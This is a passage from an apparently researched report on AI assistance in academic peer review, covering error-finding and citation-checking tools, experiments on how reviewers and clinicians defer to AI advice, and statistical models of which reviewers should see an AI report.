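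Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on 26 papers containing 29 errors in equations or proofs, all of which had led to a published correction or a retraction. The tool found 26 of the errors (89.7%), while a single call to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 (55.2%). In one paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of functions. The tool constructed a counterexample to the claim, on which the paper's main theorem depended.

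The test included only 29 errors, so the tool's true recall on papers like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. Corrections and retractions are public, so some may have been in the model's training data, and the tool may have found others in its web search. The training data applies equally to the single call, so it doesn't explain the gap between the tool and the single call.

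Google had already offered earlier versions of the tool to authors submitting to STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, in November 2025 and to ICML authors in January 2026. These versions reviewed more than 4,700 papers in total before submission, and only the authors received the reports.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
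| Found it very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Learned of a gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of it | not applicable | 31% |

Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, reported that the tool had found a subtle but fatal bug in an algorithm in time to fix it. Another author had to add seven or eight pages after the tool found a mistake that the team had missed for months. Reviewers might well have missed these errors too. Most authors who used the tool did not answer the survey, a weakness it shares with AAAI's.

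More than 90% of authors found the feedback helpful, though only 55.8% of STOC authors found it mostly grounded. A frequent complaint was that the tool wrongly declared a proof or argument incorrect. But an author can quickly dismiss ten false objections and still be grateful for one that catches a serious error.

### Why high recall is not enough

Jayaram and colleagues infer that if arXiv had run a single model call on every submission, it would have caught more than half of the errors in those retracted papers. They may be right, but their test didn't measure how many sound papers the same check would have flagged. Every paper in the test contained an error, and the researchers counted only whether the tool found it, so a tool that reported every possible error in every proof would have scored 100%.

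The number of false alarms depends on how rare serious errors are. In a made-up example, suppose a venue receives 10,000 papers and 2% have a fatal error. Suppose also that a tool flags 90% of the flawed papers, about the recall of Google's tool, and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a fatal error | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound papers | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
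| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are right, a precision of 15.5%. In general, if *p* is the share of papers with a fatal error, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of sound papers that the tool flags, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The tool correctly classifies 90% of the papers in each group, but there are 49 times as many sound papers as flawed ones, so most of the papers it flags are sound.

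If the venue automatically rejected every flagged paper, it would turn away more than five sound papers for each flawed one. But the flags would be very useful to a person who checked them. That person would find a fatal error in about one in six flagged papers, compared with one in 50 if they read all 10,000 papers.

Lowering the rate of false alarms would improve precision far more than raising recall would. With perfect recall, precision would rise only from 15.5% to 17%. If the tool flagged 1% of sound papers instead of 10%, precision would reach 65%. Precision would also rise to 69%, with the tool's original error rates, at a venue where 20% of papers had a fatal error. A venue has to test the tool on sound papers as well as flawed ones to know which of these situations it is in.

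### Checking references

Checking whether a reference exists is much simpler than checking whether a proof is correct, and it has become urgent. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The audit found that one in 2,828 papers had at least one invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 across four large collections of papers, including arXiv.

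Human reviewers often miss fabricated citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 that GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Each paper had three to five reviewers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed cases at SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, rose from three references in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

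Software can look up every reference in a paper, but the current tools raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these references, 33 were invented or had other serious problems, such as the wrong authors, and 71 were fine.

| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
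| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 47% |

These precision figures overstate how precise the tools would be in practice, because nearly a third of the references in the test had problems. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate that 0.39% of arXiv references in 2025 were invented. At that rate, if RefChecker performed as it did in the test, fewer than one in 100 of the references it flagged would be invented. The 104 references in the test came from only three documents, so the tools may do better on others, but a venue should not treat a flag as proof.

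Errors in extracting references can make real citations look invented. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about LLMs led to nothing. In November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) replaced that figure with 0.14%, or 13 invented references out of 9,012. The first audit had extracted references from PDF files, which broke many of the web identifiers, and it had extracted none from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 references it flagged has turned out to be invented.

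The second audit took the references from the authors' source files, which avoided most of these errors. Its automatic check still flagged 49 references, and only five of them were among the 13 invented ones. It missed the other eight because they looked too much like real papers. Nine of the 13 mixed details of a real paper with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of those nine had the real paper's correct arXiv number, so a tool that only checks whether the number works would have accepted them. İlter found them by checking the doubtful entries one at a time, with help from Claude.

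The *Lancet* audit also needed people to validate its results. Its leader, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, told the journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. With 125 million references, even a tiny error rate produces an enormous number of them. The team used several layers of checks, including an LLM and, at the end, independent human reviewers, and reached an accuracy of 91%. Topaz took up the subject after an AI tool added an invented reference to a commentary that Topaz was writing. Topaz missed it when checking the references, but a journal editor caught it.

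AI reviewers now seem to invent few references. Biswas and colleagues ran a commercial checker on 1,356 references from 100 of the AAAI reviews. It flagged two as fake and marked eight as uncertain. All ten existed, and the only error among them was one wrong venue. Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely invent references when asked to write short literature reviews, whereas 55% of ChatGPT's references were fake in a 2023 test. Fewer invented references would also lower the precision of the tools that look for them, because a larger share of the flags would fall on real papers.

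Venues can put up with this more easily than with false alarms about proofs, since a reference is so quick to check.

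## Whether human reviewers defer to AI

A venue can tolerate a tool that gets one finding in seven wrong if the people who read its reports notice the mistakes. Most of the good experiments on whether people notice software's mistakes come from medicine.

### Two kinds of automation bias

Researchers who study automation call it a *commission error* when a person adopts a system's wrong output, and an *omission error* when a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it.

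A trusting reviewer could make a commission error by repeating Claude Opus 4.5's false claim that the paper on air pollution in China left a known bias uncorrected. The reviewer would have to search the paper to find the lines that refute the claim.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a test relevant to omission errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information. If the deleted sentence said, for example, how many participants had dropped out of the study, a reviewer working alone might wonder about the number. A reviewer who starts from an AI list of nine other flaws may confirm all nine and submit an accurate review that doesn't mention the missing dropout figure.

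The cost of omission errors depends on how good the tool is. Let *t* be the share of flaws the tool finds, *h* the share a reviewer finds when working alone, and *e* the share of their usual effort that the reviewer still spends on looking for other flaws. If the tool and the reviewer miss flaws independently, together they find

*t* + (1 − *t*)*eh*.

Litvak's weakest system found 30 of the 100 errors. A reviewer who would find 40% alone would find 58% by using that system and still searching at full effort, but only 30% after stopping their own search. The reviewer has to keep up at least 36% of the usual effort to do as well as before. Litvak's best system found 71 errors, so even a reviewer who relied on it completely would find more than by working alone. But all reviewers who relied on such a tool would miss the errors it can't detect.

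Scores raise the related problem of anchoring. A common measure is the *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight = (final score − first score) / (advice − first score).

A reviewer who would give a paper 4, sees an AI score of 8 and settles on 6 has moved halfway towards the AI's score, a weight of 0.5. This is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as the reviewer's own judgement. People move about 30% of the way on average, according to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Anchoring is a problem when people move towards advice that is wrong or irrelevant, so an experiment has to include bad advice to detect the problem.

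### What makes deference more likely

Time pressure should make both kinds of error more common, since accepting a finding takes no time and checking it may take an hour. Searching for flaws missing from the report is even easier to skip, because skipping it leaves no specific task unfinished. But Rosbach and colleagues cite some studies in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and others in which they relied on it less. In the ICML survey, reviewers who admitted to questionable uses of LLMs often blamed their workload, and some described relying "more heavily on LLM assistance than intended".

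Fluent writing is another likely cause. A human reviewer who writes a detailed, confident paragraph about a proof has usually spent time on it, but an LLM can write an equally polished paragraph about a step it has misunderstood. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, calls this a "fluency trap". The worry is reasonable, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested it directly.

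Reviewers with little expertise in a paper's topic are less able to judge the AI report and may not notice when it ignores the field's norms. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees in medicine agree with wrong AI outputs more often. It also cites evidence that people defer more when an output is harder to check. This suggests that reviewers will defer less to a claim about a missing reference than to one about step 3 of a proof.

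The same article reports that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more. This counts against the view that AI verdicts become safe once they come with reasons. Reasons help reviewers who check them, but a reviewer can also be persuaded without checking.

### Experiments on other expert work

AI assistance can greatly improve experts' work even while they follow many of its mistakes. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 American physicians examined 750 ultrasound images twice, once alone and once with AI, at least four weeks apart. They detected 54.2% of abnormal findings alone and 88.5% with AI. With AI, they also raised fewer false alarms and took 23 seconds per image instead of 40.

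When the AI system missed an abnormality, though, the physicians missed it too 70% of the time, and when it raised a false alarm, they agreed with it 76% of the time. Not all of this was deference, since physicians working alone missed 46% of abnormalities, and the images the software got wrong were probably harder than average. The false alarms are stronger evidence of deference, because physicians working alone wrongly reported an abnormality in only about 19% of normal cases. The analysis of AI mistakes was exploratory, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

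LLM advice, which is closer to an AI report on a paper, can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o, and about 70% did. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

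Physicians who received AI advice without errors scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received advice with errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, made that comparison and found that wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved alone.

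Studies have found much lower rates of deference when experts commit to an answer before seeing the AI system's. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The experts did better overall with AI, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one after seeing the AI system's. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. These rates are much lower than the ultrasound figures partly because they count only mistakes that replaced a correct answer.

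The AI estimates influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. A time limit didn't make the experts abandon correct answers more often, but it made their errors larger when they did. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted review is a poor sign that they checked it.

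Two experiments with radiologists show how much experience can matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the earlier one, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. The first ten suggestions they saw were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine radiologists looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, and the AI system marked some harmless features as suspicious.

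| Readers' experience | Falsely flagged brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI | The same scans, with AI | Mammograms rated correctly when AI was right | Mammograms rated correctly when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.3% | 23.3% | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 60.0% | 46.7% | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 63.3% | 63.3% | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Highly experienced readers ignored the false alarms about aneurysms but followed many of the wrong suggestions about mammograms. Each aneurysm percentage is based on only 30 ratings. The mammogram suggestions came from the researchers, not a working AI system, and had a high error rate.

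People don't always trust machines more than they trust one another. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists' second opinions on mammograms first read by either a human or an AI. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the error. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

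Experts can also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to work with or without an LLM. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% for physicians with the LLM and 74% for those without it, while the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A venue should therefore worry about reviewers who dismiss a correct AI finding as well as those who repeat a false one.

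Code review resembles peer review more closely than reading scans does, because the reviewer has to search a long document for many kinds of problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted flaws in small programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a GPT-4 review and some from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted flaw.

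The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. They concentrated on the parts of the code it had pointed to, whereas developers without an AI review commented on a much wider range of places. Those with the GPT-4 review reported more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they saved no time, even with the complete list, because they had to understand and check each comment. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better one would point to more of the right places. But narrowing the search in this way leads to omission errors, and the developers did it even though they were checking the comments they had received.

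### The ICML 2026 experiment

Kim, Deng and colleagues ran the largest experiment in peer review itself. They randomised both papers and reviewers to compare ICML 2026's two reviewer policies, one that banned LLMs and one that allowed limited use.

They started with the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, moved a random 10% (1,686) to the ban, and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy. Comparing the two groups shows whether the reviewers' policy affects a paper's outcome.

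| Outcome | Ban on LLMs | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. The extra length may explain some or all of the higher rating, since other research has found that people rate a review more highly when it is padded with useless text.

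The comparison of papers was somewhat diluted, because a paper under the permissive policy could still have reviewers working under the ban. Randomising reviewers avoids this. Kim and colleagues took reviewers who were willing to follow either policy and whose papers all allowed LLMs, and randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use. They then compared reviews of the same paper across the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. Reviews by people who could use LLMs were about 5.5% longer. The average difference in score was 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

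This is good evidence that allowing limited use of LLMs doesn't change average scores much. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a reviewer receives an AI verdict, because the permissive policy prohibited asking an LLM for one. Reviewers who used LLMs chose their own tools and questions, and the researchers didn't see the LLMs' answers, so they couldn't tell whether a reviewer had repeated a false finding.

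Many reviewers in both groups also broke the rules, which makes the effect of using an LLM harder to estimate. In a sample of reviews, AI-detection software classified 48.2% of those by people randomised to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% for limited use. If the rule changed the behaviour of only 13% of reviewers, the difference between the two groups, the confidence interval would allow an average effect of about half a point on each of their scores (0.071/0.13). The later survey suggests a much larger change in behaviour, with 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reporting that they used an LLM, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. That would reduce the largest plausible effect to about 0.1 points. But the survey included reviewers who had chosen their policy, and they probably differed more in their use of LLMs than the randomised reviewers did.

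Deference could also change which papers are accepted without changing the average score or the acceptance rate, if LLMs led reviewers to raise their scores for some papers and lower them for others. The overall spread of scores was also nearly identical under the two policies, which makes large changes in both directions less likely but doesn't rule out a change in which papers received the high scores.

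A study of ICLR 2024 linked an AI-assisted review to a 3.1-point higher chance of acceptance, which may seem to conflict with the ICML result. The ICLR study compared similar papers without randomisation, and, as Wang and colleagues note, it inferred AI use from the text of the reviews. Reviewers who use LLMs may simply be more lenient. The ICML result can't settle the question, because sampling error alone could change its difference in acceptance rates by about two points in either direction.

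### AI feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

ICLR 2025 ran a different experiment, in which reviewers received AI advice about their own reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system of five cooperating LLMs, all running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, checked it for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. The system then suggested improvements, which the reviewer could ignore. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs saw the suggestions.

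The system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, and reviewers revised 26.6% of them, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The feedback therefore probably led to about 17 more revisions per 100 reviews. Revisions added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews, all from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Without knowing which version was which, they preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

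Most reviewers ignored the AI's advice, and reviewers adopted only about 18% of its suggestions. This is some evidence against blind deference, but here ignoring the advice took less work than following it. When an AI report contains a ready-made criticism or score, following it is easier. Reviewers were also more likely to revise their reviews if they had submitted them well before the deadline, so some who ignored the feedback may just have run out of time.

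Some reviewers followed the advice very closely. One had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The AI feedback included two suggested questions about adapting the method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The questions were sensible, but the paper's authors would have thought they were the reviewer's own.

The feedback had little effect on verdicts, as one would expect, since the system did not receive the reviewers' scores and had instructions not to introduce new criticisms. Average score changes did not differ significantly between the groups. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

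Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, then surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received the feedback. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that seemed to challenge their authority to evaluate the paper. They often found a comment relevant but doubted that it added much substance. Perhaps experts accept AI help with their wording more readily than with their judgments, in which case AI scores would influence them less than the medical experiments suggest. But these reviewers had already formed an opinion of the paper when they received the feedback, and a reviewer who reads an AI report before forming one is less able to resist its influence.

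### What reviewers report about themselves

In the AAAI pilot, 13.8% of the reviewers and area chairs who answered the survey agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. The AI reviews contained no scores, so these answers are at most evidence about the influence of findings and arguments. The 13.8% may also include reviewers who changed their minds because the AI review had found a real error, as Biswas and colleagues hoped they would, so it is not a rate of bias.

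The true influence could easily be larger. To know whether an AI review changed their evaluation, reviewers would have to know what they would have thought without it. They may remember changing a score from 6 to 4, but someone who read the AI review before scoring has no earlier score to compare with. Omission errors are even harder to report, because reviewers who never thought to ask about the missing participants don't know they overlooked them. Rosbach and colleagues could detect bias among pathologists because they had each expert's unaided estimate and the correct answer, neither of which the AAAI survey had.

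People may also prefer to think of themselves as independent. Of the ICML reviewers who used LLMs and answered the question, 83.7% said they had read and verified the output "extremely carefully" or "very carefully". Conscientious people were probably more likely to answer, since 41% of respondents reported winning the conference's top award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Even so, one respondent admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

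Of the ICML reviewers who used LLMs, 57.2% said this made them more confident in their evaluations. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in computer science that found no correlation between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews. An area chair who favors confident reviewers could therefore give more weight to AI-assisted reviews even when those reviews are no better than the others.

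Area chairs may defer to AI too, but much less is known about them. Of 72 ICML area chairs who described how they had used LLMs, 45.8% had used one to combine the views in several reviews. The LLM can give one reviewer's objection too much space or leave it out. An area chair who works mainly from the summary would then make an omission error about the reviews rather than about the paper.

### Whether reviewers stick to their own first scores

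One experiment has tested anchoring in peer review directly, though without AI. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers change their scores too little after authors answer their criticisms. They recruited 108 researchers who had or were pursuing a PhD to review a fake paper in a mock conference.

The paper's main result appeared in an animated graph. The control group saw the full animation, in which the new method raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The experimental group saw only a frozen frame, in which the rating had risen to 2.23. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the researchers told them that a technical error had frozen the graph, showed them the full version and let them revise. If reviewers anchor on their first scores, the revised scores should be lower than the control group's.

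After the correction, reviewers in the experimental group scored the paper no lower than those in the control group. Liu and colleagues measured the difference by the chance that a randomly chosen control reviewer gave a higher score than a randomly chosen experimental one, where 0.5 means no difference. For the quality of the paper's evaluation, this chance was 0.64 before the correction and 0.49 afterwards. For the overall score, it fell from 0.59 to 0.50.

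The frozen graph had lowered overall scores only modestly, so an experiment with 108 people could have missed partial anchoring. Reviewers could also blame their first score on the broken graph, which made it easy to change their minds without admitting they had misread the paper or giving in to an author.

If reviewers readily give up their first scores when they see new evidence, scoring a paper before reading the AI report may not protect them much from a report that is wrong but convincing. Liu and colleagues cite another experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing invented scores presented as other reviewers'. But a randomised trial at ICML found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions. Nobody knows whether reviewers would trust an AI score more than a fellow expert's, less, or about the same.

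### The missing experiment

No published experiment has given reviewers AI reports with known mistakes and measured how many of those mistakes the reviewers repeat. Nor has any randomly assigned AI verdicts to reviewers and measured how much their scores change.

The closest design is the one NeurIPS drew up for its 2026 conference. The organisers randomly assign each paper on a participating reviewer's list to be reviewed without AI, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them, and the organisers record every exchange between reviewer and LLM. These records will show what reviewers ask and how much of the answers they use, which the ICML experiment could not. But the organisers don't plant errors in the papers or the LLM's answers, so they will often be unable to tell sensible agreement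 from deference. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a study at a language-technology conference that measures how useful and accurate AI reviews are, not whether reviewers follow them.

A direct test would use papers with planted flaws and assign reviewers at random to four groups:

- no AI report
- a report that is accurate but leaves out half of the flaws
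- the same report with a few false findings added
- the accurate report with a high or low score chosen at random

Comparing how often the first two groups miss flaws that the report left out would measure omission errors. The third group would show how often reviewers repeat false findings, and the fourth how far an arbitrary score moves their own. A real conference could hardly run this experiment, because false findings and random scores could lead it to reject papers that deserved acceptance. A mock conference like the one Liu and colleagues ran would avoid that problem, although its reviewers would have less at stake and probably more time.

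The experiment could be fairly modest in size. Suppose reviewers working alone find 40% of the flaws that the report leaves out, and reviewers with the report find only 30%. Each group would need about 360 opportunities to spot a flaw for an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. If the report leaves out four flaws in each paper, that is 90 reviewers per group, or somewhat more because one person's successes and failures are related. Running the experiment with area chairs would matter even more to the dispute over AI verdicts, since they would receive the recommendations.

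## Who should see the AI report

An AI report can make every reviewer more accurate and still leave the editor with a worse basis for deciding. This happens when the reviewers all adopt the report's mistakes, because the editor can then no longer use one reviewer to correct another. So a venue has to decide who sees the report, as well as whether it is good enough to use.

### Why reviewers' errors have to differ

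We can treat each reviewer's score as the paper's true quality plus an error. One reviewer might overrate a paper because its subject appeals to them, and another might underrate it after misreading a table. The average of their scores is usually closer to the true quality than either score, because the errors partly cancel. If both reviewers misread the same table, averaging doesn't remove that error.

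*Error correlation* measures how far two reviewers make the same mistakes, from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (identical errors). If each of *m* reviewers has error variance *v*, and any two have error correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

*v*(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) / *m*.

The average score of three reviewers with unrelated errors has a third of the variance of one reviewer's score. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has two thirds of that variance, so the three are equivalent to 1.5 independent reviewers. The variance never falls below ρ*v*, the correlation times the variance of one reviewer's score, however many reviewers the editor adds.

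### When every reviewer reads the same report

*Fighting Fire with Fire* builds its model of AI-assisted review on this idea. Each reviewer reads the AI report and submits the score

(1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate,

where *w* is the weight the reviewer gives the AI. If the reviewer's own error variance is *s* and the AI's is *z*, the variance of the panel's average is

*w*²*z* + (1 − *w*)²*s*/*m*.

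Adding reviewers shrinks the second term. It does nothing to the first, because every reviewer has absorbed the same AI error.

The table shows an example with three reviewers and an AI system exactly as accurate as each of them (*m* = 3, *s* = *z* = 1).

| Weight on the AI report | Error variance of one reviewer | Error correlation between two reviewers | Error variance of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
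| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

A reviewer who wants the most accurate score of their own should give the AI a weight of 0.5, since it is as good as they are. If all three reviewers do this, each halves their own error variance, but the panel's error variance stays the same. With four reviewers, the panel's error variance would rise from 0.25 without AI to 0.31. The best weight for a panel of three is 0.25, which treats the AI as one opinion among four. As long as the reviewers' own work stays equally good, the report helps the panel at any weight below twice the best one and harms it at any weight above that.

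Reviewers can't set this weight precisely, and most don't know what weight they give. The average person moves about 30% of the way towards advice, which would be close to ideal here. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells gave the AI estimate almost as much weight as their own, and at that weight nearly all of the benefit is lost. *Fighting Fire with Fire* cites research suggesting that people follow wrong algorithmic advice partly because they are uncomfortable disagreeing with a system their institution has endorsed. A journal's official AI report has that kind of endorsement.

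Heavy reliance on AI also makes the panel look more trustworthy. At a weight of 0.8, the typical gap between two reviewers' scores is a fifth of what it would be without AI. An editor who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would trust this panel most, even though it is the least accurate in the table.

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers put as much work into their own estimates as before. If having the report makes them careless and *s* doubles, a weight of 0.25 gives a panel variance of 0.44, which is worse than using no AI. But the report could also improve their estimates, by saving them time on mechanical checks and leaving more for the argument. *Fighting Fire with Fire* doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger, and recommends that journals withhold the report from some reviewers at random to find out.

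For simplicity, the model assumes that all reviewers give the AI the same weight and that their own errors are unrelated to one another's and to the AI's. Human reviewers with similar training probably share some errors already, so a panel without AI would do worse than 0.33.

The most important assumption is that the AI's errors average out to zero. If the AI consistently underrates one kind of paper by an amount *b*, the bias adds *w*²*b*² to the panel's average squared error on those papers. With *b* = 1.5 and the best weight of 0.25, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.39, so the panel would score those papers more accurately without the AI. An editor who sees the AI's score separately can correct a known bias, such as scoring every paper two points too high. Once reviewers have blended that score into their own, the editor doesn't know how much to subtract.

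### One reviewer, all of them or only the editor

An AI report that makes each reviewer more accurate can leave the editor less informed. This is the central result of the economist Joshua Gans's analysis of which reviewers should get the report, as summarised by Fourie (2026) in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*. Gans (2026) gives several reasons in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*. Two reviewers with the same report can repeat each other's mistakes, investigate related parts of the paper and miss the same things. An editor who already has the report learns from a human review only what that review adds to it. If the report helps reviewers while they investigate, giving it to just one of them can therefore be better than giving it to both or neither, because one reviewer then has the AI's help and the other provides an independent check.

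In the model from *Fighting Fire with Fire*, the panel's error variance depends heavily on the reviewers' restraint. The variances below use the same numbers as before.

| Reviewers who see the report | They give it weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Two | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

The editor should show the report to all three reviewers if they give it less than a third of the weight, to two if they give it between a third and a half, and to one if they give it more than half. A venue that doesn't know how its reviewers will react has good reason to show it to only one, because the possible loss is small. Even if that reviewer copied the AI's score outright, the panel would be at 0.33, no worse than without AI.

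This advice changes if the AI is much more accurate than the reviewers. With an AI error variance of 0.25 and a weight of 0.5, the error variance of the average score is 0.26 if one reviewer sees the report and 0.15 if all three do. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews now beat unusually good human reviews on every measure they could construct. If AI judgements are also much more accurate, sharing them widely is less risky, though a bias against one kind of paper would still reach every reviewer.

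A venue can also give the report only to the editor. An editor who weighs it equally with three independent reviews reaches 0.25, the best result in the table, without relying on the reviewers' restraint. The editor can still trust the AI too much, and one who gives it a weight of 0.8 ends up at 0.65, just as the reviewers did. But the human reviews stay independent, so a second editor can weigh them again.

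The drawback is that no reviewer checks the AI's findings, and a busy area chair can check only the simple ones.

Sharing can do harm even if the report contains only findings and no score. Suppose an AI tool finds half of a paper's serious flaws, and each of three reviewers working alone would find 40% of them. Suppose also that reviewers who have read the report find only 20% of the flaws it left out, because they search less. If the misses are unrelated and someone confirms the tool's correct findings, the share of flaws caught is

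- 78% with no AI report
- 74% if all three reviewers read it
- 86% if one reviewer reads it
- 89% if only the editor does.

The second figure is the lowest because all three reviewers neglect the same places. If they all read the report but still searched as hard as before, the panel would catch 89%.

One compromise is to release the report after reviewers have submitted their reviews, so that they can check its findings without having copied its score. Gans points out that the report still affects the reviews if reviewers know in advance which issues the AI will check. They may sensibly leave the references to the AI and spend longer on the argument, but they may also leave it the proofs. The system that Biswas and colleagues tested for AAAI missed about a quarter of the planted errors in equations, proofs and similar material. Reviewers who relied on such a system would all miss the same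 errors, even though none of them had read the report when they wrote their reviews.

A venue can also give the report only to authors, as ICML did with Google's tool, according to Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*. This protects the reviewers' independence, but it may make papers more alike. When Baumann and colleagues had LLMs rewrite papers in response to AI reviews, the average similarity between papers rose by 6.5%.

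### How alike AI reviews are

The evidence suggests that using several different AI systems reduces shared mistakes less than a venue might expect.

In their study of papers from *Nature* journals, Kim and colleagues compared the criticisms that different reviewers made of the same paper. Criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of pairs, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers used three models from three competing companies.

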